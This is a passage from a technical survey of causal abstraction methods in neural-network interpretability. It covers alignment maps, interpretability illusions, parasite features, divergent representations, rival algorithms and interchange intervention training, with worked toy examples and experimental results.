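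Geiger and colleagues also consider allowing only "natural" mappings, or first deciding on independent grounds what the parts of a system represent. Either would need a justification that goes beyond the interventionist view of causation. On that view the translation of M* is acceptable, because it specifies exactly how to control the circuit and lets us change one high-level variable while leaving the other alone. They therefore accept that M* implements the original circuit, relative to a broad enough class, but deny that every true claim of this kind is a good explanation.

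### Prediction as a guide to the right maps

On their account, the choice of maps should depend on what we want the explanation for. If we cared only about a fixed list of inputs, perfect control would be almost all we could want. But we usually also want to know what the system will do on inputs we haven't tried or after further training, and the task often has no precise boundary.

Suppose a child can do the hierarchical equality task with shapes and faces. If the child compares the objects in each pair and then compares the results, we would expect the same method to work with arrows, as long as the child can tell up from down. A mapping that we built as a lookup table for shapes and faces gives us no reason to expect success with arrows.

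Geiger and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Huang and colleagues in which variables found with linear maps helped to predict a language model's behaviour on variants of a task, such as asking whether a price falls within a range when the price is in Turkish lira instead of dollars. Such predictions are possible only if the model uses those variables for the new inputs.

The experiment with new names supports this answer. It distinguished the trained model from the untrained one even with a RevNet as the map, so the result did not depend on banning non-linear maps. Researchers can use the same approach by training the map on one kind of input and testing it on another.

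However, testing on ordinary held-out data is not enough. In the equality task, the objects are random vectors, so practically every object in the test set was new, yet the RevNet still scored over 80% on the untrained network. In the task with three pairs, it fitted the wrong algorithm almost perfectly on held-out inputs from the same distribution as the training inputs. Inputs from a different distribution might have exposed the mistake, but the reply from generalisation leaves open how different they should be, and what to do if two rival algorithms both still fit the network.

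Geiger and colleagues also understate the theorem's practical threat. They stress that Sutter and colleagues found the required interventions hard to learn, even with RevNets. That is true of the algorithm that copies the first object, but in most of the other experiments the RevNet learned a near-perfect map.

The claim "this network implements this algorithm" is incomplete until someone names the class of maps, and the theorem makes it empty only when that class is unrestricted. This leaves open which class to use for a given network. Sutter and colleagues compare the problem to the older debate about how complex a probe should be, which never produced an agreed rule. They lean towards linear maps for Pythia because the scores of those maps followed the model's own performance, but they say they can't justify this formally. In some cases even the linear maps scored higher than the model's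 accuracy, so they may have learned part of the task themselves. *Parasite Features* (2026) reports that some linear maps also find spurious causal pathways, so researchers still need to check each match after restricting the class.

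## False matches and rival matches under simple maps

A linear map can't use the lookup table behind the theorem on non-linear maps, but false matches can still occur. A swap along a single direction can change a network's output exactly as an algorithm predicts, but through a pathway the network doesn't normally use. Researchers have argued since 2023 about how to recognise such cases and whether they are a problem.

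### The interpretability illusion

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, illustrate the worry with a network that copies its input x to its output Y through three hidden neurons:

H1 = x

H2 = 0

H3 = x

Y = 2·H2 + H3

On every input, H3 alone determines the output. H1 contains x but has no connection to the output, so it is called disconnected. H2 could change the output but is 0 on every input, so it is called dormant. Two swaps can be compared with 1 as the base input and 5 as the source input. The first replaces H3 with its value on the source input. The second replaces the sum H1 + H2 in the same way and keeps the difference H1 − H2 fixed, as DAS would if it had learned the direction (1, 1, 0).

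| Run | H1 | H2 | H3 | Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Input 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Input 1, with the source's H3 | 1 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Input 1, with the source's H1 + H2 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 5 |

Both swaps give the source's answer. The sum differs between the two inputs only because of H1, and it affects the output only because of H2. Swapping the sum therefore uses the difference in H1 to change H2, raising it to 2, a value that no input produces. Makelov and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion, because the direction seems to carry x to the output although the network doesn't use it for that. DAS compares only the outputs, so it can't distinguish the two swaps.

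Real transformers have many dimensions where this can happen. Each MLP layer in GPT-2 small computes 3,072 activations, then multiplies them by a matrix to produce 768 numbers. The matrix therefore has a null space of at least 2,304 dimensions, and changing the activations within that space doesn't affect the layer's output.

Makelov and colleagues looked for an illusion in indirect object identification, where the variable is the order of the two names. They trained one DAS direction in the MLP activations of layer 8 and another in the hidden state after that layer. Earlier circuit research had found that this MLP layer contributes almost nothing to the task. The table shows the percentage of the logit gap between the right and wrong names that each swap closed. Above 100%, the wrong name has the higher logit on average, which is the goal of the swap.

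| What the swap replaces | Gap closed | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP layer | −8% | 0% |
| DAS direction in the MLP layer | 47% | 4% |
| The same direction without its null-space part | 14% | 0.2% |
| Whole hidden state | 124% | 55% |
| DAS direction in the hidden state | 141% | 75% |
| The same direction without its null-space part | 128% | 63% |

Swapping the whole MLP layer has no useful effect, but swapping one direction inside it closes almost half the gap. Removing the part of that direction that doesn't affect the layer's output eliminates most of this effect. The direction in the hidden state keeps nearly all of its effect under the same test, and Makelov and colleagues regard it as a genuine match.

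Makelov and colleagues also connect the illusion to fact editing, where researchers change a small part of a weight matrix so that a model states a different fact. Such edits can work even in layers that don't seem to store the fact. Their paper shows that swapping one direction is roughly equivalent to such an edit, so an edit could also work by activating a dormant direction.

### The reply

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". On their view, the swap reveals a real fact about a distributed representation. We can rewrite the copying network's output as

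Y = (H1 + H2) − (H1 − H2) + H3

On every ordinary input, this is x − x + x. We can therefore describe the network as passing on three copies of x, two of which cancel, and swapping the sum changes one of the cancelling copies. Mathematically, the coordinates that give this description are as valid as the original neurons. Makelov and colleagues accept this for their toy network, but say that in GPT-2 such coordinates would have to mix the MLP layer with other components. They also think it implausible that so many MLP layers would contain pairs of representations that cancel perfectly.

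Wu and colleagues then apply the null-space test to H3, which both sides accept as genuine. Removing the part of the direction (0, 0, 1) that the output weights ignore leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2), and a swap with this vector keeps only 20% of the original direction's effect. They conclude that the test rejects genuine directions.

The calculation doesn't support this. The remaining vector has a length of about 0.45, and Makelov and colleagues rescale it to length 1, as a swap along a direction requires. In this network, rescaling removes the loss completely, whereas Wu and colleagues state that it would make the loss larger. The test has a different flaw here, since the illusory direction also passes it. When a network has one output, that output depends on only one direction of the hidden layer, so the test always ends up swapping that direction. This flaw doesn't apply to an MLP layer with 768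 outputs.

They are right more generally that overlap with the null space of later weights does not by itself prove that a direction is unfaithful. The activations that inputs produce can have components in that null space, so a faithful direction can too.

They also object to the evidence from GPT-2. A swap that changes 4% of answers, in a model that gets over 90% right, looks to them like a failure to find the variable. They warn that the logit measure can exaggerate an effect, since lowering the probability of the right name from 0.505 to 0.5025 would close half the logit gap between the two names without changing any answer. In this task, however, the right name typically starts about 33 times as probable as the wrong one. Closing 47% of that logit gap would lower the ratio to about 6, so the effect is real, though too weak to count as a match by IIA.

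Their strongest objection is to a factual recall experiment in which Makelov and colleagues trained a direction on a single pair of facts. Such a direction only has to produce one known answer and would probably not work for any other fact.

When Wu and colleagues repeated the main experiment, they got an IIA of 70% in the hidden state and 4% in the MLP activations. The two groups agree on where the variable is located, but disagree about what to call a direction that controls the output through a pathway the network doesn't normally use.

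### Parasite features

*Parasite Features* describes a broader kind of false match. A linear map can link a direction that separates inputs into two classes with another that steers the output, even if the network doesn't use the first to control the second. The network may use both directions, so this kind of match requires neither a null space nor a dormant direction.

Its main example is a rule that English doesn't have. Suppose a masculine subject took a singular verb and a feminine subject a plural one, so that "the man next to the counter" continued with "is" and "the woman next to the counter" with "are". A competent language model doesn't follow this rule. Imagine that its hidden state has two coordinates:

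- g, the subject's gender, is −1 for masculine and 1 for feminine.
- n, the subject's number, is −1 for singular and 1 for plural.

The model chooses a plural verb when n is above 0 and ignores g. "The man" is therefore (−1, −1) and "the woman" is (1, −1). Now let the alignment map re-describe the state by two new coordinates:

u1 = g

u2 = n − g

This map is linear and invertible, since n = u1 + u2. Suppose we treat u1 as the variable that controls the verb, and copy its value from "the woman" into "the man". The base, "the man", has u1 = −1 and u2 = 0. After the swap, u1 is 1 and u2 is still 0, so n = 1 and the model outputs "are". The swap raises g by 2 while holding n − g fixed, so n also rises by 2. Changing gender under this map therefore changes the verb, even though gender has no effect on the verb in the model itself.

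| Base | Source | State (g, n) after the swap | Model | Invented rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| man | woman | (1, 1) | are | are |
| woman | man | (−1, −3) | is | is |
| man | man | (−1, −1) | is | is |
| woman | woman | (1, −1) | is | are |

A rotation can't stretch one coordinate relative to another, but it can have the same effect if the model encodes gender more strongly. Suppose g is −3 for "the man" and 3 for "the woman". Replacing the value of g + n for "the man" with the value for "the woman", while keeping g − n fixed, gives the state (g, n) = (0, 2), which also produces a plural verb.

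*Parasite Features* proves that the algorithm is an abstraction of the network under some linear map if the classes are well separated along one direction and the states lie far enough from the point on the other direction where the output changes. The map can then make the link strong enough that a swap between classes changes the output, but weak enough that variation within a class does not. A similar theorem with stricter conditions covers rotations.

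The last row of the table shows that the theorem must also assume that the network gives the algorithm's answer before the swap. For two inputs of the same class, the proof shows only that the swap leaves the output unchanged, so an output that differed from the algorithm's before the swap still differs after it. The model outputs "is" after "the woman", whereas the invented rule requires "are". No alignment map can fix this, because swapping a state into itself changes nothing. The full rule is therefore not an abstraction of the model, and testing ordinary inputs would be enough to reject it. In the experiment, the researchers used the unchanged verb as the training target for same-gender pairs, so they didn't test the full rule.

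This limits the gender example more than the general warning, because a researcher would normally propose an algorithm that gives the right answers on ordinary inputs, and the proof holds for such an algorithm.

### Gender, carrying and other tests

The experiments used maps only slightly more flexible than rotations. Each map rotates the whole hidden state, applies an invertible linear map to two of the new coordinates, and swaps one of the two. For the gender rule, the researchers trained the maps on 400 sentence pairs and tested them on 50 new pairs. In pythia-1b, a language model with a billion parameters, the swaps made subject gender control verb number, most strongly in layer 4. Rotations alone had a weaker effect.

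Such effects also appeared in two other models. In Qwen2-1.5B, the best swap made the intended verb form about 17 times as probable relative to the other form, compared with 8 times for the best rotation. In GPT-2 Medium, the best rotation did as well as the more flexible map, at about 12 times. Restricting the map to rotations therefore does not reliably prevent false matches. Genuine agreement between subject number and verb number gave a larger effect, about 74 times in pythia-1b, but a researcher without this comparison could easily mistake a factor of 12 for evidence of a genuine match.

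Nobody would seriously propose the gender rule. The carry in two-digit addition is more worrying, because *MIB* lists it as a plausible variable. Llama-3.1-8B adds two-digit numbers with over 99% accuracy, yet rotations had failed to isolate a carry that could be swapped reliably. The more flexible maps succeeded, best of all in layer 20. Three further results suggest that they had found a parasite feature:

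- *Removing the subspace.* Deleting the two coordinates from the hidden state lowered accuracy on addition only from 99.1% to 98.8%. Deleting random pairs of coordinates gave 99.12% on average.
- *Changing the effect.* Swapping a carry should change the answer by 10. The researchers trained the same kind of map to change it by each number from 1 to 9 instead, and every one succeeded at least 96.6% of the time. Removing the carry from 17 + 25 could thus turn 42 into 39, which makes no sense as arithmetic.
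- *Mapping the plane.* They moved inputs to many points in the plane of the two coordinates and recorded how the answer changed. Inputs with and without a carry were separated along one diagonal, while the answer changed along the other. For genuine verb agreement, each class of inputs lay in the region that produced its own verb form.

The second result is the most persuasive because it is a control. If a map can attach the carry to any change in the answer, we learn little from its success with 10. The ablation is weaker evidence, since networks can compensate for missing components. We also can't use ablation to test the gender rule, because the model doesn't follow that rule. The picture of the plane depends on having only two coordinates, and a parasite feature's two directions don't have to be at right angles.

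A more basic difficulty is that *Parasite Features* offers no general test for whether the two directions are causally independent in the network, which the definition requires. The case of gender and verb number is clear because the two are unrelated in English. Carrying and adding 10 are related, so we have to judge that case by the experiments. Llama may also have a real carry variable that it stores non-linearly.

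The null-space illusion is a special case in which the separating direction has no effect. The reply that overlap with a null space is normal doesn't address parasite features. In the example above, the model may use both coordinates, gender to choose "he" or "she" and number to choose the verb.

### States that the network never visits

Raising H2 to 2 put the copying network into a state that no input produces. In *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) call such states divergent representations and argue that interventions routinely create them.

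It is hard to swap coordinates between states without sometimes producing a state outside the original set. Suppose the states for one class of inputs fill a circle of radius 1 around the origin. The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both in the circle, but combining the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside. Swaps are guaranteed to stay inside only if the shape is a box with sides parallel to the axes. Grant and colleagues also found measurable divergence in language models with three common methods, including Boundless DAS.

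Some divergence is harmless. If the change lies in the null space of the next weight matrix, it has no effect on the rest of the network. If later layers use only the sign of a variable, it doesn't matter that a swap combines a value of 5 with other activations that normally accompany a value of 2. Whether a change is harmless also depends on the claim. A change that cancels out in a layer's output may still mislead someone who wants to know what each weight in the layer does.

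The harmful cases activate hidden pathways, which are parts of the network that stay inactive on ordinary inputs of the relevant kind. One example is a network that assigns an input to class A if any of three neurons is active. The third neuron is active when h1 + h2 − h3 − h4 is above 0, where h1 to h4 are the activations of the previous layer. This never happens on ordinary inputs, where class A inputs activate one of the other two neurons instead.

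A common way to turn a class B state into a class A state is to add the average difference between the classes, which here is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). Adding it to the class B state (0, 0, 1, 0) gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5). The third neuron receives 0.5 + 0.5 − 1 + 0.5 = 0.5 and becomes active, while the other two stay inactive. The network outputs "A", as intended, but through a neuron that does not contribute to recognising real class A inputs.

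A divergent state can also look harmless until something else changes. In an extended version of the same network, a separate context signal can push the answer to a third class, C. Ordinary states need a signal above 1.25 for this, but the divergent state needs only 0.75. Tests that used only signals below 0.75 would miss this difference.

Grant and colleagues propose to keep swapped states close to natural ones while training the alignment map. For each swap, they collect ordinary inputs for which the algorithm's variables have the values that the swapped state is supposed to have. They average the hidden states of these inputs and call the result h\*. They then add a penalty to the usual DAS loss, where ĥ is the state after the swap and cos is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors:

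penalty = ½‖ĥ − h\*‖² − ½ cos(ĥ, h\*)

On the price-range task used to introduce Boundless DAS, giving this penalty a small weight reduced divergence without lowering IIA. In an artificial task with ten classes, a version of the penalty applied only to the relevant subspaces cut a measure of divergence from 0.032 to 0.007, and IIA was above 99% with and without it. Alignments trained this way also transferred better to classes not seen in training.

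The penalty would probably help against the gender map. For the swap from "the woman" into "the man", the natural states with a feminine subject are all at (1, −1), where the verb is singular, so the penalty would work against the plural verb that the map is meant to produce. A looser check of only whether the model ever reaches the swapped state would miss the problem, because the swap leads to (1, 1), which is where "the women" would be.

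Grant and colleagues acknowledge that their penalty reduces all divergence, harmful or harmless, and that a small divergence can still activate a hidden pathway. They have no general method for telling which divergences undermine a given claim.

### Several algorithms, one network

Even if every match were genuine, there might be too many of them. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks small enough to be searched exhaustively for rival explanations. Their main example has two hidden layers of three neurons each and computes XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. XOR has many equivalent formulas, such as "(p or q) and not (p and q)" and "(p and not q) or (q and not p)". They counted 56 within the depth they allowed.

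Méloux and colleagues tested only two candidate algorithms and matched variables to groups of neurons, without any rotation. Both algorithms fitted the network with an IIA of 100%, and there were 159 different ways to align them. They also worked in the reverse order, first looking for parts of the network that compute XOR on their own and then interpreting them. They found 85 such circuits, which had an average of 536 consistent interpretations each in terms of logic gates.

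Larger networks had more explanations. The median number of perfect alignments rose from 8 to 3,700 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, but only up to four gates. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 working circuits.

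These counts overstate the disagreement because Méloux and colleagues treat two alignments as incompatible if they place the same algorithm in different neurons. Both alignments can be correct when a network copies a value from one layer to the next. The two algorithms with perfect scores are harder to dismiss. They show that a perfect IIA is not enough to conclude that a network uses one algorithm rather than another, even with the simplest possible alignment map.

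How much this matters depends on the purpose of the explanation. Méloux and colleagues note that the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics describe different underlying quantities but make the same predictions. Someone who only wants to predict or control a network on familiar inputs may be content with either of two algorithms, though the two could give different predictions after further training. Preferring the simplest explanation didn't narrow the candidates to one in these experiments. Méloux and colleagues suggest stricter criteria, such as a causal justification for every component that an explanation leaves out.

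### Which differences between descriptions are harmless

Two descriptions of a network may also differ without being rivals. A quantity is identifiable if the data and the researchers' assumptions determine it uniquely. For some methods, researchers can prove only block identifiability, meaning that the method recovers the right groups of coordinates, or blocks, but not the individual coordinates within each block. One analysis might describe a block by two numbers and another by their sum and difference.

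In *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?*, Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger (2026) prove that a change of coordinates preserves every constructive abstraction built on a given set of blocks exactly when it applies an invertible function to each block separately and then reorders the coordinates. Researchers must keep track of where each block's coordinates end up after the reordering. A change that mixes blocks will break at least one abstraction, though it may leave a particular one intact.

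Their counterexample has two binary variables, x1 and x2, each in its own block. Replacing them with y1 = x1 XOR x2 and y2 = x2 loses no information, but holding x1 at 0 now means setting y1 equal to y2, which doesn't fix y1 at one value. Recovering x1 also requires both new coordinates, so x1 no longer has its own block.

The gender map fails in the same way. If gender and number are the true blocks, the coordinate n − g mixes them, so changing g while holding n − g fixed changes number as well as gender.

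Zaghw and colleagues also tried to carry interventions from one trained network to another. They trained eleven autoencoders, networks that compress and reconstruct data, on artificial data with known factors. Each had two blocks of two coordinates. One served as the reference, and four of the other ten reconstructed the data well enough to be used. They changed one factor by editing a block in the reference network, translated the edit into the coordinates of the other four, and compared the outputs with the correct ones. The error was at most 1.2% of the variation in the data, compared with 0.8% for ordinary reconstruction.

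The theorem assumes that someone knows the blocks and has an exact abstraction built on them. In the experiment, the autoencoders had two separate blocks by design, and the researchers used labelled examples to identify which factor each represented. For a language model, nobody knows the true blocks in advance, and the theorem doesn't show how to find them.

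## Training a network to realise a chosen causal model

In interchange intervention training (IIT), researchers decide in advance which neurons should carry each variable of a causal model, then change the network's weights until it responds to swaps as the model predicts. Distributed alignment search instead keeps the weights frozen and looks for the directions that carry a variable. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2022) introduced IIT in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*, hoping that knowledge of a task's structure could make up for gaps in the training data. Choosing the alignment also avoids a search that the Stanford AI Lab post describes as astronomically large for current networks.

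### The loss and the procedure

The IIT loss looks almost the same as the one for DAS, except that the weights θ take the place of the rotation:

loss(θ) = Σ CE(H(b, s), L_θ(b, s))

As before, H(b, s) and L_θ(b, s) are the outputs of the causal model and the network after a swap from the source s into the base b. Each training step goes as follows:

1. Pick a base, a source and one variable of the causal model.
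2. Swap the variable's value in the causal model. The resulting output is the label.
3. Swap the activations of the aligned neurons in the network.
4. Compare the network's output with the label, and adjust the weights to reduce the cross-entropy.

Researchers usually add the ordinary task loss, so that the network also learns from runs without a swap.

In step 4, the weights before the swap receive gradients from both runs, because they compute the inserted activations from the source input and the other activations from the base input. Suppose an early weight c multiplies the input, and the output after the swap is a·c·s + d·c·b, where s is the source input, b is the base input, and the first term comes from the inserted neuron. The derivative with respect to c is a·s + d·b, so both inputs affect how c changes. If we treated the inserted activations as constants, the a·s term would vanish.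 The network could then learn to use the inserted value, but gradients from the source run would no longer improve how the early weights compute it.

### One update to an "and" network

Geiger and colleagues illustrate the method with another small network for "p and q", again with inputs of 1 for true and 0 for false:

H1 = 0.45·x1 + 0.05·x2

H2 = 0.05·x1 + 0.5·x2

Y = H1 + H2 − 1

The network outputs "true" if Y is above 0. Its output is correct on all four inputs, since Y is 0.05 for (1, 1) and at most −0.45 for the others. The causal model has one variable for p and one for q, and the alignment pairs H1 with p and H2 with q.

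There are 16 ordered pairs of inputs and two variables, which makes 32 swaps. Each swap combines H1 from one input with H2 from another (or the same one), and the answer should be "true" only if x1 is 1 in the first and x2 is 1 in the second. That leaves four combinations, each of which two different swaps produce:

| H1 comes from | H2 comes from | Y before the update | Y after the update |
|---|---|---|---|
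| (1, 1) | (1, 1) | 0.05 | 0.23 |
| (1, 1) | (0, 1) | 0 | 0.18 |
| (1, 0) | (1, 1) | 0 | 0.18 |
| (1, 0) | (0, 1) | −0.05 | 0.13 |

Before the update, only the combination in the top row gives "true". The other three combinations produce six failed swaps, four of which are ties at exactly 0. All the swaps that should give "false" do so, so 26 of the 32 swaps (81.25%) are correct. The network fails because each neuron also depends slightly on the other input. On (1, 1) this adds 0.1 to the sum, and without it Y would be −0.05.

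The training step swaps p from the source (1, 0) into the base (0, 1). In the causal model, p becomes true and q was already true, so the label is "true". In the network, H1 is 0.45, H2 is 0.5 and Y is −0.05. The logistic function turns this into a probability of 0.4875 for "true", which is 0.5125 too low. A step size of 0.1 reproduces the published result. The bias rises by 0.0512, and so do the weight from x1 to H1 and the weight from x2 to H2. The output weights rise by 0.0512 times the activations they multiply. The two weights of 0.05 stay the same, because their inputs were 0. The new network is

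H1 = 0.5012·x1 + 0.05·x2

H2 = 0.05·x1 + 0.5512·x2

Y = 1.0231·H1 + 1.0256·H2 − 0.9488

All four combinations in the table now give "true". Y is at most −0.28 in the other twelve combinations, so all 32 swaps are correct. The network also still gives the right answer on ordinary inputs. Traces of the other input remain, but the network no longer depends on them.

### What a loss of zero guarantees

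Geiger and colleagues prove that if the loss is zero over all pairs of inputs, the causal model is an abstraction of the network. The loss is a sum of terms that cannot be negative, so each must be zero. If a term can be zero only when the two outputs match, then every swap has the predicted effect, as the definition requires for a model with one intermediate variable.

Every swap can succeed even when the cross-entropy is above zero, as the "and" network shows. After the update every swap succeeds, but the network gives "true" a probability of only 0.53 in the combination it trained on, so the cross-entropy there is still 0.63. Cross-entropy never reaches zero, because the logistic and softmax functions never give an answer a probability of exactly 1. But a cross-entropy below 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2) on every pair is enough for every swap to succeed, because the right answer then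 always has a probability above one half.

It is hard to train on every pair. In one of their experiments, Geiger and colleagues had 500,000 training examples, which make 250 billion ordered pairs of base and source, and they trained on about a million. A low loss on those pairs is evidence, but not a guarantee, that the loss is low on other pairs of training inputs, and it is weaker evidence about new kinds of input. When the causal model has several variables, training with the basic loss also swaps only one at a time, so it doesn't cover joint swaps. It also never swaps the neurons outside the alignment, and this omission turned out to matter.

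### Three experiments from 2022

Geiger and colleagues compared IIT with two other ways of using the same causal model, on tasks where the test inputs differ systematically from the training inputs. In multi-task training, a linear classifier learns to predict each variable from the aligned neurons, and the network's weights change to make this easier. In data augmentation, researchers combine parts of existing inputs into new ones, and the causal model supplies the labels.

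The first task, MNIST pointer-value retrieval, uses a grid of four handwritten digits. The top-left digit determines which of the other three is the answer: the top right for 0–3, the bottom left for 4–6 and the bottom right for 7–9. The training set omits 1–3 from the top right, 4–6 from the bottom left, and 0, 7, 8 and 9 from the bottom right, so each digit is missing from exactly one of these positions. The causal model has a variable for each of the four digits, aligned with the matching quarter of an early layer in ResNet18, an image network.

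All the networks got at least 99% of the training images right. The other results, in per cent, were:

| Training | Test accuracy | IIA, training images | IIA, test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.0 | 88.8 | 20.6 |
| Multi-task | 0.0 | 89.4 | 20.5 |
| Data augmentation | 90.9 | 98.9 | 92.0 |
| IIT, same-position swaps only | 0.1 | 99.5 | 16.9 |
| IIT | 93.9 | 99.0 | 94.9 |
| IIT and multi-task | 96.0 | 99.1 | 96.6 |

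The full version of IIT also swaps digits between positions, for instance from the bottom left of the source to the top right of the base. Geiger and colleagues call this typed training, because it treats all four variables as the same type. Without it (fourth row), IIT produced a nearly perfect abstraction on the training images and failed completely on the test images. This makes sense because same-position swaps never put a 2 at the top right, whereas typed swaps do so inside the network. Data augmentation puts a 2 there in the image and comes within about three points of full IIT. Most of the gain therefore comes from using the fact that a digit means the same thing in every position, and only a little from applying it inside the network rather than to the image.

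In the second task, ReaSCAN, an agent in a grid world receives a command such as "walk to the small red circle" and must produce the right sequence of actions. The causal model extracts the target's size, colour and shape from the command, finds the target, and computes its horizontal and vertical distances from the agent. Geiger and colleagues assigned each property 25 of the 75 numbers the network computes at the noun, and each distance 50 of the 100 numbers in a later state.

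In the first of four tests, the target was a yellow square, after training with yellow circles and red squares but no yellow squares. In the second, the target was a small cylinder. In the third, the target lay to the south-west, a direction missing from training. The fourth required 11 to 13 actions, while training sequences had at most 10. The table gives the percentage of action sequences that were entirely correct, averaged over three runs, with IIA in brackets.

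| Training | New colour | New size | New direction | New length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 56 (44) | 42 (36) | 0 (0) | 6 (0) |
| Multi-task | 77 (68) | 39 (46) | 0 (0) | 9 (0) |
| IIT | 74 (71) | 66 (65) | 0 (5) | 10 (5) |
| IIT and multi-task | 80 (71) | 75 (75) | 15 (12) | 26 (8) |

IIT alone clearly beat multi-task training only on new sizes. Combining the two did best throughout, though it still failed most of the time on new directions and lengths. Geiger and colleagues did not compare these methods with data augmentation on this task. They also report that results depended substantially on which neurons they chose for each variable and how they paired the examples.

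The third task was MQNLI, the artificial sentence pairs on which an earlier BERT model had reached 88.5% accuracy. That model seemed to have learned only part of the algorithm for comparing sentences, so Geiger and colleagues tried to teach it one more part, the relation between the two verb phrases. For example, "happily eats some stale bread" entails "eat some bread". They aligned the variable for this relation with the hidden state above the first sentence's verb. IIT brought both accuracy and IIA close to 100% when they used layer 6 or later, but did less well with earlier layers.

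Data augmentation also produced a network that solved MQNLI perfectly, but its IIA stayed very low. IIT therefore doesn't improve accuracy here. Its advantage is that we know which neurons represent the relation between the verb phrases. Despite its low IIA, the augmented network may also represent this relation, in neurons that weren't tested.

### Networks with known circuits

A network that realises a known causal model is useful for testing interpretability methods. For example, we can run a circuit-finding method on the network and check whether it finds the right circuit. Tracr can turn short algorithms into transformers, but most of their weights and activations are zero, unlike those of ordinary trained networks. For *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) used Tracr transformers as causal models and trained more ordinary transformers to match them.

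Plain IIT wasn't good enough for this, because it never intervenes on neurons outside the alignment. Suppose the causal model computes 3x + 2, and the network adds up three neurons with the values 3x + 2, x and −x. Only the first belongs to the alignment. If we run the network on the base input 1 but give the first neuron its value from the source input 5, the output is 17 + 1 − 1 = 17, as the causal model predicts. The other two neurons cancel in every such intervention, so IIT has nothing to correct. But if we swap the second neuron alone, the output changes from 5 to 5 + 5 − 1 = 9, so a circuit with only the first neuron leaves out parts that affect the output.

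Gupta and colleagues therefore add a second loss and call the result Strict IIT. This loss penalises the network if, after a component outside the alignment is swapped, the output differs from the correct answer for the base. They trained the main networks until every tested swap inside the alignment had the predicted effect and every tested swap outside it had none. In networks trained with plain IIT, components outside the intended circuit often changed the output. In the strict versions, nearly all of these components had no effect, and none changed more than 9% of outputs.

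The result depends on the kind of intervention, however. Replacing outside components with their average also had almost no effect, but setting them to zero sometimes had one. In one network, zeroing a single outside component could change every output. The strict loss doesn't prevent this, because swapping a component that always contributes the same amount changes nothing, while zeroing it removes that contribution. Gupta and colleagues concede that their circuits may not be entirely true, though many researchers consider zeroing an unreliable test.

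The collection contains 86 small transformers, each with one task. Tests on it settled at least one comparison that earlier work had left open. ACDC, which removes connections one at a time and checks whether the output changes, found the true circuits more accurately than subnetwork probing, which uses gradient descent to learn which parts to keep. Strict IIT may have influenced this result, because the trained networks had unusually small gradients, which could put gradient-based methods at a disadvantage. One gradient-based method, edge attribution patching with integrated gradients, did about as well as ACDC, though.

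Other researchers have since built on the collection. For *MIB*, researchers trained a network in the same way to perform indirect object identification, and the training took 70 hours on one high-end GPU. When a network's circuit is known, researchers can count how many of the connections a method reports are real and how many real ones it misses. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) did this for three methods on 16 of the collection's networks and found that 72–81% of the errors were missed connections.

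Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, used 84 of the circuits to test whether AI agents can work out what each component does. The right answers came from the original programs. The best agent correctly assigned 79% of components to one of five roles, and the highest accuracy in describing a circuit's overall task was 83%. The agents usually started with reasonable hypotheses but failed more often when testing them.

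Strict IIT doesn't always work. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) describes an attempt to add 30 more programs. One took too long to compile, and 21 of the trained transformers did not reproduce their program's behaviour on new inputs, which left eight.

### Predicting blood glucose

In these benchmarks the causal model is correct by design. Esponera and Cinà (2025) tried IIT with a model of a real process, the change in blood glucose, in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks Applied to Glucose Prediction*. People with type 1 diabetes need to know how their blood glucose will change after a meal. The simulator simglucose, which the US Food and Drug Administration has accepted as a substitute for some preclinical trials, tracks 13 quantities, such as the glucose in the stomach and the insulin in the liver. It may be too slow for an insulin pump, so a small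 network that follows the same causal structure could be useful.

They built a network with one module for each quantity and connected the modules as the variables are connected in the simulator. To get a causal model without loops, they collapsed the simulator's time steps into one and removed some of the feedback terms between glucose and insulin levels. They trained and tuned the network on 200 virtual patients and tested it on 30 others. Compared with standard training, IIT reduced the typical error by about 16 mg/dL for predictions 30 minutes after breakfast and by about 23 mg/dL at 45 minutes. The gains at one and two hours were smaller.

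The evidence is preliminary. Esponera and Cinà considered the sample too small for a significance test, and the results of the ten training runs with and without IIT overlapped. When they used the simulator with its feedback terms, none of the four networks improved on every measure at every time. The best of these had a mean squared error of 1,340 at one hour, compared with about 500 for two published models, although the tests of those models were easier. All the patients were simulated. In the main experiment, the simplified simulator also generated the correct answers, so IIT trained the network to follow the same process that produced its test data.

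The IIT loss can be broken down by module, unlike an ordinary prediction error, so researchers can see which parts of the physiology the network has learned least well. The loss was highest for glucose in the plasma, in the tissues and under the skin.

### Who supplies the causal model?

Esponera and Cinà warn that if the causal model is wrong, IIT will teach the network the wrong model. If the model gives wrong answers on ordinary inputs, researchers will probably notice, because the IIT loss will conflict with the task loss. But a wrong model can also give the right answers. For example, "(p and q) or (q and r)" is logically equivalent to "q and (p or r)", and Sutter and colleagues trained networks to store the intermediate variables of either formula. The training data don't favour either one, so the choice is entirely the researcher's.

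The objection has less force when people specify the part of the structure they know and leave the rest to the network. The causal model for the pointer task includes the rule about where to look, but not how to recognise a handwritten 7. It takes each digit from the dataset's labels, and the network has to learn to recognise the digit from the image. This still requires labels for all four digits in the grid, while standard training needs only the final answer. For many tasks, such as continuing arbitrary text, nobody can write down even a partial model with much confidence.

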